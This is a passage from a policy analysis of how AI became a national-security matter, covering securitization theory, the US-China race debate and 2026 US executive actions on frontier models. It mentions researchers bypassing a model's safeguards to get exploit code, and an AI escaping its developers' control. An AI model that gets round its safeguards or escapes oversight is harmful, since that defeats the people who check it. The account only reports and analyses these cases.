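The article also puts more weight on timing than Sears did. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most of them recognised the danger, armies, alliances and defence policies depended on it, and removing it had become very difficult. A technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how dangerous it is, a problem social scientists call the Collingridge dilemma.

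### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States gave them up to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire them. Biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones, so American research might have helped a poor country to threaten a rich one. The United States also had a nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

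Belfield doubts that this case should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspection system that could have detected the programme. The great powers did agree to act, but Sears defines failure by whether the response was enough to reduce the danger, and for many years the convention did not stop Soviet scientists from increasing it.

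The ozone layer is a clearer example. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying it. They later agreed to phase them out almost completely, and the layer is slowly recovering. But chemical companies could make substitutes, and no country's military strength depended on aerosols or refrigerators.

### What Sears said about AI

Sears placed AI among the failures. He argued that governments had treated it mainly as a technology for national supremacy, so warnings about the danger to humanity had not produced an agreement to act. In a separate paper, he assessed states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and concluded that the United States, Russia and China were the ones that could destroy humanity. He was also planning a paper on AI and great-power politics, with "superintelligence" and "doomsday machine" scenarios.

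He was judging the case while it was still at an early stage. He died two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than two months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. His verdict therefore covers a period when few leaders had heard the warning from anyone they took seriously. Failing to reach leaders with a warning is different from leaders hearing it and choosing to race.

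Later events have not clearly overturned his verdict. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks about AI in May 2026. But a month later the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries. He described two barely controlled races, one between superpowers and one between a handful of companies.

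### Futerman's case against the race

Futerman argues that *Situational Awareness* promotes the outcome Sears warned about. National-security institutions usually respond to a threat by seeking military strength and a favourable balance of power. Once officials believe their country's survival depends on having the best AI, Futerman expects them to race even without a serious competitor. He gives two precedents. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and it later worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

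If he is right, Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then give up part of it for safety has a serious flaw. The government has to treat AI as a matter of national survival to build the lead, but the same officials would later have to let China catch up a little, which they would have learned to fear. Futerman concludes that the government would have to desecuritize AI just when the stakes looked highest.

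He thinks a national framing also rules out the alternatives too early. Governments that believe AI will decide which of them survives are unlikely to trust each other enough to pause or to run a joint project. He cites the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence. He also accuses Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning, using the rivalry to show that a pause is impossible and then using that impossibility to show that the country has to treat AI as a rivalry.

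Futerman expects safety-minded researchers to lose influence once the national-security establishment takes over. Aschenbrenner compares his own circle to Leo Szilard, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. Futerman replies that Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried and failed to make the world safer from the weapon they had helped create. Teller kept his influence and, by Futerman's account, used it in the 1980s to spread false claims about Soviet capabilities.

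Another risk is war. A rival that shared Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack first if it saw the United States getting close. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe the same danger, using a strike on data centres as the example. Futerman sees some hope, since governments that cannot be sure of winning may prefer that nobody builds such a system. He thinks they might also find it easier to negotiate than in 1946, because no country yet has a superintelligence to give up.

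The Collingridge dilemma weakens that comparison. By 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb could do. Before superintelligence exists, governments have less to surrender but also less reason to believe the warnings. Another of Futerman's hopes looks weaker than it did in 2024. He suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a government project could pay for it, so a country could effectively pause by not starting one. But in Ferguson's account, companies are already racing without such a project.

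Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has faced the same complaint. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses him of treating China as an existential threat and points out that he never mentions the United Nations.

### Does the framing cause the failure?

Futerman wrote that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. One reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. The objection is fair, because Sears counts a case as a failure only if states do not deal with the danger, which makes it trivially true that failures leave people in danger. The claim that the national framing produces these failures still needs evidence. Futerman admitted that his wording was poor and agreed that critics should contest this causal claim. He also called the definition slippery, since he could imagine governments acting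 effectively even though macrosecuritization had failed. This concession is important because it allows that a purely national policy might work.

Ten cases are few for a causal claim, and scholars disagree about which to include and which succeeded. Belfield would have asked Sears why he left out the limits on anti-missile systems, which Belfield considered an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Adding that case and reclassifying biological weapons would change the list noticeably. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, whereas Sears counted both the effort to stop nuclear weapons spreading and the response to nuclear winter as successes.

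Rivalry may also cause both the national-security framing and the failure of talks. Two governments that already distrust each other will talk about national survival and refuse each other's inspectors. In that case the talks would fail even if everyone involved spoke about humanity. Sears's theory allows for this, because the distribution of power is one of the conditions that decide which account wins. The more the distribution of power matters, the less difference an essayist or a campaign group can make by choosing other words.

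Rivalry can't fully explain why the 1946 Baruch Plan failed, since the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they agreed on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer. Sears would attribute the difference to the account that leaders accepted, but how much governments had to give up explains it about as well. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs, the Americans had little use for biological weapons, and industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In the failed cases, governments would have had to give up the bomb or fossil fuels. Sears's ten cases can't easily separate the two explanations, because leaders find it easier to talk about humanity when they have little to give up.

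If framing decides the outcome, advocates who describe AI risk as a national-security matter do harm. Their language matters less if the outcome depends on how much governments would have to give up. In that case, a broad agreement will be hard to reach for as long as governments expect advanced AI to bring great wealth and military power.

Several readers defended parts of Aschenbrenner's position. One agreed that he had been wrong to call his conclusion obvious, but said the opposite conclusion was no more certain. Another quoted his argument that a treaty would be too easy to break. Futerman answers this kind of worry by arguing that close mutual surveillance, backed by an implicit threat of force, could make a secret project too risky. The readers also identified a key technical question, whether the few extra months Aschenbrenner hopes for would be enough. Someone who expects the problem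 to take decades would see almost no benefit in a lead of that size.

One reader objected on more practical grounds that, given strong political opposition to AI safety in the United States, there was no way forward without persuading national-security officials, who might in turn persuade Republicans. Futerman answered that pessimism about macrosecuritization is no reason to adopt a strategy with such a poor record. He pointed to work that needs no emergency, including technical standards, tests of AI models and legal obligations on companies. The reader wanted only outreach to officials, not an AI version of the Manhattan Project, but expected the outreach to lead more or less inevitably to such a project.

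### Who speaks for humanity

Sears and Futerman compare national securitization with a humanity-wide alternative. Hardly anyone has tried this alternative, so its dangers are easy to overlook. Hobson and Corry (2023) point out in *Existential security* that somebody has to decide what humanity needs, likely a powerful state or a small group of security experts. They fear a "hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity" and note that governments have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilisation.

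The Baruch Plan fits their worry quite well. It was a proposal to save the world, but it would have left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs for an unspecified period, so from Moscow it could look like a proposal to preserve American power.

Hobson and Corry also argue that a threat to everyone can justify more surveillance than a threat to one country. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. National emergency powers usually apply only within a country's borders, and people can sometimes leave.

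Sears came to share part of this concern. Belfield recalls a 2020 conversation in which Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and said that his own work had obscured differences between communities. This concern doesn't make a race between nuclear powers any safer, but it means that replacing "America" with "humanity" in a speech would not by itself make emergency powers safe.

### When national measures protect everyone

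Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's account, but they think the effects depend less on the referent object than on how speakers describe the threat and what governments then do about it. For example, a government that fears a biological attack might make AI companies limit what their models can do in biology. It might also tighten the screening of orders for potentially dangerous DNA. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but preventing an epidemic would also protect people in other countries.

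They also see national action as a possible first step towards cooperation, since using an existing state is easier than building an international institution. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, because states gave these up for their own reasons before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. Lewis-Jones reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. He wants to abolish nuclear weapons for humanity's sake, but thinks this will happen only if states come to see abolition as part of their own national security.

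The biological weapons case supports only part of this argument. The United States stopped out of national interest, but the Soviet government evidently thought that cheating served its own. A government that gives something up for selfish reasons can change its mind when its calculation changes, and without inspections other governments may not find out. The history of the bomb also suggests that if states act alone first and seek an agreement later, they may by then depend on the technology they need to limit.

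The measures that governments might take on AI differ a great deal in this respect.

| Measure | Benefit to the country | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting models' help with biological weapons | Protects its citizens from an attack | Lowers the risk of a pandemic |
| Guarding model weights | Keeps them from a rival state | Keeps them from terrorists too, but may prolong a lead that the country uses to race |
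| Building military AI faster | Possible advantage in war | Pushes rivals to hurry and take less care |
| Attacking a rival's data centres | Stops the rival from pulling ahead | Could start a war between great powers |

The two framings align most easily when the danger comes from someone both governments fear, such as a terrorist group, or from an AI system that nobody can control. A country then loses nothing when its rival becomes safer, and may even gain. The framings conflict when the benefit comes from being ahead, because one country's gain is then the other's loss. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect the balance to depend on how dangerous leaders think AI is, how hostile they are to their rivals and how large an advantage they expect from having the best system.

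Guarding model weights belongs to both categories, so it helps show how far the two sides disagree. Futerman supports better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights, but thinks governments can achieve both through ordinary politics, without treating AI as a matter of national survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would accept the same protection even if fear of China motivated it. The two sides still disagree about what that motive leads to, since a government that guards the weights to stay ahead of China also has a reason to build the next model faster, while one that guards them because terrorists might misuse them has no particular reason to do so.

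Loss of control is harder to classify. An AI system that escapes its developers' control threatens every country, including the one that built it, so in principle a selfish government has as much reason to prevent it as one that cares about everybody. In practice, its leaders have to believe that the danger is real and that their rivals are also holding back. Kritski and Almeida think this will be harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because AI capabilities change very quickly and are difficult to measure. Oppenheimer's panel could build its plan around uranium, which comes from mines that inspectors can visit.

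## Who gains authority

In the United States in 2026, power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, went mainly to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the White House. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks. Congress passed no new law giving these offices their new role. They relied on an executive order, a presidential memorandum, a confidential letter and an informal request to a company.

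### From safety to security

Governments renamed their AI safety institutes before any powers changed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies test advanced models. RUSI counts the changes among the signs of securitization and describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. By October 2026 the American centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which reporters shorten to CAISSI.

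The new names gave neither institute the power to command a company. The American government already had access to unreleased models before the change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, examine major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading company or require anyone to publish the results. Officials did change the purpose they gave for this work. The Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

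In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. A company was therefore the first to present this danger as urgent, and giving up sales to do so made its warning more believable than a speech would have been.

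Officials could also check the warning. The NSA has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency's interest suggests that the model's hacking ability was more than marketing, though it doesn't prove that the model would have caused a disaster in public hands.

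### Executive Order 14409

The White House took about two months to respond, and President Trump almost didn't sign anything. He rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly objected. According to Tech Policy Press, Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a scornful name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

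On 2 June Trump privately signed a weaker version of the AI executive order. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days of early government access to new models, and that the final one set 30. The signed order is about hacking, and its stated aims include national security and "global AI dominance". It contains nothing about human extinction or loss of control.

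Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with frontier models and puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, only has to be consulted.

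These officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting several other offices, but the order does not list Commerce among them. An intelligence official therefore decides which commercial products need special handling, using a measure the public can't read. Developers may see assessments of AI models "as appropriate".

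The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, although people often describe it as a 30-day review before public release. The partners use their early access to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Being chosen is also a commercial advantage, and the order gives officials a say in who gets it.

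The section ends with a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so no official can cite the order as grounds for blocking a release. But the clause covers only its own section. The order's general provisions leave departments' existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports, and give companies no right they could enforce in court. Trump had promised that this order would not become a licensing scheme, which left open whether another law might create one.

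*New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, called the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. The Congressional Research Service focused more on the order's gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the threshold might cover too few models, and agencies had to fund new work from existing budgets. The White House later told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

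The NSA took up its role eagerly. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event. As Defense One pointed out, he might have meant using finished models or testing unreleased ones. The NSA now has reasons to want both, because it judges whether a model is dangerous enough for special treatment and, as a customer, wants powerful hacking tools for its own work. These roles can fit together, since people who hack for a living are good judges of hacking ability. But they can conflict if, for example, the agency would rather exploit a flaw that a new model has found than see a trusted partner repair it.

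### NSPM-11 and the quarrel with Anthropic

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. Most of it concerns buying AI faster and from more suppliers. It also directs defence and intelligence chiefs to help "willing" companies protect their technology, for instance by vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and improving data centre security. Aschenbrenner had asked for much of this in 2024, though he wanted it to be compulsory and far stricter.

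Two provisions of the memorandum give the government power over its suppliers. Defence and intelligence agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. A classified annex was to follow.

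A dispute that began earlier in the year helps explain these provisions. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models to be available for "any lawful use". When Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai think the memorandum's main purpose is to redefine the relationship between the government and the leading AI companies, so that suppliers no longer set "red lines" of their own.

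The government was reasonably concerned that a supplier could switch off a model the military relied on in combat over a disagreement about a mission. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from another supplier. The designation went further by treating a disagreement over contract terms as a threat to the armed forces. The NSA's exemptions also make it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they kept using the supplier's most powerful model for sensitive work.

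### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

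The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow finding and said that applying the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

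Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters before, including one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. But in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

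The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains several weaknesses in Commerce's legal argument. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted people of every foreign nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if that law covers the models, Commerce still has to show that using one counts as an export.

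Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or code, and the export office said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce might reply that a rival with access can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its executable version, which is also possible but difficult. Export rules do not treat giving the executable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay therefore calls the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

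Commerce also needed fewer officials to agree because it acted by letter. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through such a review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Four House members from both parties had already asked whether Commerce had skipped a legally required public notice.

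Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He told the committee that the government makes its own assessments, but when members asked whether his office had done one, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is unclear whose assessment justified the directive.

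Anthropic also tested whether other models could reproduce the results of the Amazon researchers' method. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to them and the details of the test could try to repeat it. If the result holds, the directive removed a product from the market without removing anyone's access to the dangerous ability.

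Commerce eased its block in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The executive order also uses the phrase "trusted partners", but there choosing them is part of a voluntary arrangement. In Lutnick's letter, the phrase described the organisations that the government would allow to use a restricted product.

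On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, staff for joint research and a large allocation of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the government still ended the dispute with more access than before, and without having defended its reading of the export rules in court.

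### GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but instead offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told followers, "Bad news." On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly later that month.

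OpenAI mentioned no order, licence or letter. The framework that the executive order called for did not yet exist, and officials had until August to design it. The company did as the government asked. It may have agreed with the government about the risk, and developers had been voluntarily releasing models in stages since GPT-2 in 2019. But Altman plainly didn't want the delay, and he had just watched the government take a competitor's main product off the market.

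### The White House and CAISI

CAISI seemed well placed to gain from all this because its staff knew how to test models, but it remained small and poorly led. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since.

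Control of the centre meanwhile moved towards the president's staff. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes these details to a report in The Information. A White House official explained the move by citing poor coordination with Commerce and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made.

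In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but the account fits the plan from October. An informal arrangement needs no order or public notice, and Congress has no document to examine.

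Critics quoted in the story fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A tester whose results reach the president directly may have more influence, but companies and outside researchers have less reason to trust the results if the president's staff can change them.

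Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The head of the intelligence agencies now coordinates federal policy on a mostly commercial technology, which appears to be a clear gain for the security establishment, but the appointment may reflect Trump's trust in Clayton more than any plan to put intelligence officials in charge. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and he had been in the intelligence job for only a few months. Trump told him to maintain American leadership in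 AI and said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

### Is this licensing without a law?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to a licensing system. By his account, the government now decides what standards a frontier model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The order may describe the process as voluntary, but companies saw from the directive what could happen if they displeased the government, and OpenAI acted accordingly two weeks later.

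Conner worries most about abuse. Because the administration has kept the finished framework secret, it could in theory name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a rival's. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but he sees the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a reason not to give officials the benefit of the doubt.

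There are several objections to Conner's argument. The executive order explicitly rules out licensing, and Trump rejected a draft because he thought it might obstruct companies. A government that wanted to control every release would be unlikely to have cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30 or exempted open-weight models. BGR considers the voluntary framework a workable starting point. Mythos-class hacking ability was new, and doing nothing about it would also have been risky. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process with a basis in law.

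"Licensing without a statute" also describes the two cases imprecisely. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic and cited a statute, although Congress wrote that statute for exports. OpenAI faced no requirement. Neither case resembles an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for medicines, in which every company must apply, officials publish the criteria and applicants can appeal.

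Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for Conner's view. A congressman asked what would make the next AI company come forward if the programme was voluntary. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He was telling Congress that he could use export controls against companies that declined to volunteer. A company that heard this would be unwise to treat the framework as optional. But the testimony doesn't show that the government planned the system from the start, and two releases in a single month are weak evidence that there is a system.

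The European Union shows that early government access doesn't have to work this way. The AI Act publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to demand access to general-purpose models and bring in outside experts to evaluate them. RUSI considers this contrast central. In its view, the American approach is new because the threshold is classified, while government access itself is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. RUSI also notes that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone, and that a company the Pentagon has just labelled a risk has little leverage to refuse.

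### Emergency or routine

The Copenhagen School would judge each step by two tests: whether officials went outside the normal rules, and whether they justified doing so by citing a threat to survival. Most of what happened in 2026 fails at least one test.

| Step | Instrument | Who gained | How exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming of the institutes | Ministerial decision | Hardly anyone | Routine |
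| Supply-chain designation | Procurement power | Pentagon | Exceptional use of an existing power |
| Executive Order 14409 | Published order | NSA director | Mostly routine, with a secret threshold |
| NSPM-11 | Presidential memorandum | Defence and intelligence chiefs | Mostly routine |
| Directive of 12 June | Confidential letter | Commerce | Exceptional |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Informal request | The administration | Borderline |
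| CAISI's new reporting line | Informal instruction | White House | Routine |

The executive order is closer to what Corry calls riskification. It sets up continuing tests that companies can legally decline. Paris School scholars would see more in the order because they look at who does the daily work. It moves the judgement about dangerous models from a standards institute to an intelligence agency, through a sentence about consultation that few voters will read. The change to CAISI's reporting line is similar. White House staff routinely supervise federal offices without anyone declaring an emergency, but the change still affects who sees the test results first.

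The directive is the strongest candidate for an extraordinary measure. Commerce acted within hours, gave the company no detailed reasons, needed no other department's consent and stretched a rule about foreign military intelligence to cover a product that ordinary people were using for office work. A defender could answer that Congress created export controls for urgent cases like this, and that an official who uses a legal power is acting within the law. The poor fit between the rule and the product weakens that defence.

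Even so, the directive fits the theory awkwardly. In his letter, Lutnick invoked national security but made no public case that the country's survival was at stake, and because the letter was confidential, it had no audience to persuade. The only consent that mattered came in 2018, when Congress passed the export-control law. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka advise looking for the audience that empowers somebody to act. Here, that audience was legislators who had never heard of Fable 5. Officials could take an exceptional step without winning an argument about AI because Congress had already granted them the power after earlier arguments about other technologies.

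The supply-chain designation followed a similar course. The Pentagon took a power meant to prevent sabotage and used it against an American company in a dispute over contract terms. The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify. The government broke no rule by asking OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI could have refused. If Anthropic's models had stayed available, the request would look like ordinary cooperation between a company and its regulators. But it came two weeks after the directive, and it gave the administration roughly the result of a licence requirement without the legal argument that a second directive would have invited.

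## What becomes secret

In 2026 the US government kept three things about frontier models from the public: the test it uses to measure how well they can hack, CAISI's reports on the models it had examined, and the rules of the voluntary testing programme that Executive Order 14409 called for. Officials classified the test because the order required it. They also told CAISI to stop publishing, and they did not release the rules. American law offers several other ways to keep technical knowledge secret, and some apply to work that private people did with their own money.

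### The legal routes

| Route | Who decides | What it covers | Does it reach private work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | The president and authorised officials | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Only once the government controls it |
| "Restricted data" | Congress, through a definition in law | Nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Yes, in the government's reading |
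| Invention secrecy orders | Defence agencies, through the Patent Office | Patent applications | Yes, if the inventor applies |
| Export controls | Mainly the Commerce Department | Transfers of technology to foreigners | Yes, but not published research |
| Confidentiality agreements | The people who sign them | Whatever they agree on | Yes, for those who sign |

Most official secrets start with a decision by an official. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information if they can identify the damage to national security that its disclosure could cause. The information must also belong to one of several listed categories, such as scientific matters related to national security, and the government must own, produce or control it. The NSA can therefore classify the score a company's model gets on an NSA test, but not a training method the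 company's engineers worked out on their own. The order also forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or restrain competition.

Nuclear secrets differ in that no official has to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines restricted data as all data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to produce energy, except for data the government has released. Such information is "born secret". The government interprets the law as covering even an idea that a citizen works out at home from published physics. Under that interpretation, a chatbot that produced a workable warhead design would also have produced restricted data. AI research has no equivalent category, and Congress would have to pass a law to create one.

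Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year. It can renew the order indefinitely, and in recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he designed at his university. He protested in public, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. AI companies can avoid this law by not applying for patents, and they usually protect their best training methods as trade secrets already.

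Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June. The controls exempt published information and research that scientists ordinarily publish, so they mostly affect knowledge its owner already keeps private. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

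Confidentiality agreements bind only the people who sign them, but they can cover almost anything. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, although the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. Testing frontier models also depends on agreements. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Companies are unlikely to hand over such models without a promise that officials will guard them, so Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements".

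### How the physicists' silence became law

Aschenbrenner presents Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy as a model for AI researchers. The campaign began before the Second World War and at first failed. In February 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish experiments on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's group published that spring anyway, and Szilard and his colleagues then released their own results.

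The physicists tried again to keep their results secret once Europe was at war. According to a history of classification cited in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), Szilard was perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940. Fermi then withheld his graphite measurements. That summer, two physicists in Berkeley published their discovery of an element heavier than uranium. Gregory Breit then organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission, and authors agreed to delay publication. Fermi later recalled that "secrecy was not started by generals, was not started by security officers".

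This arrangement had no legal force, and the physicists could end it whenever they liked. That changed when the Army took over the bomb project in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, distrusted Szilard and tried to have him interned. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them, and the Army classified the petition. Five years after Szilard tried to keep a few measurements from Germany, the system that grew out of his idea kept his political objections from the American public. Congress made much of that system permanent in the Atomic Energy Act.

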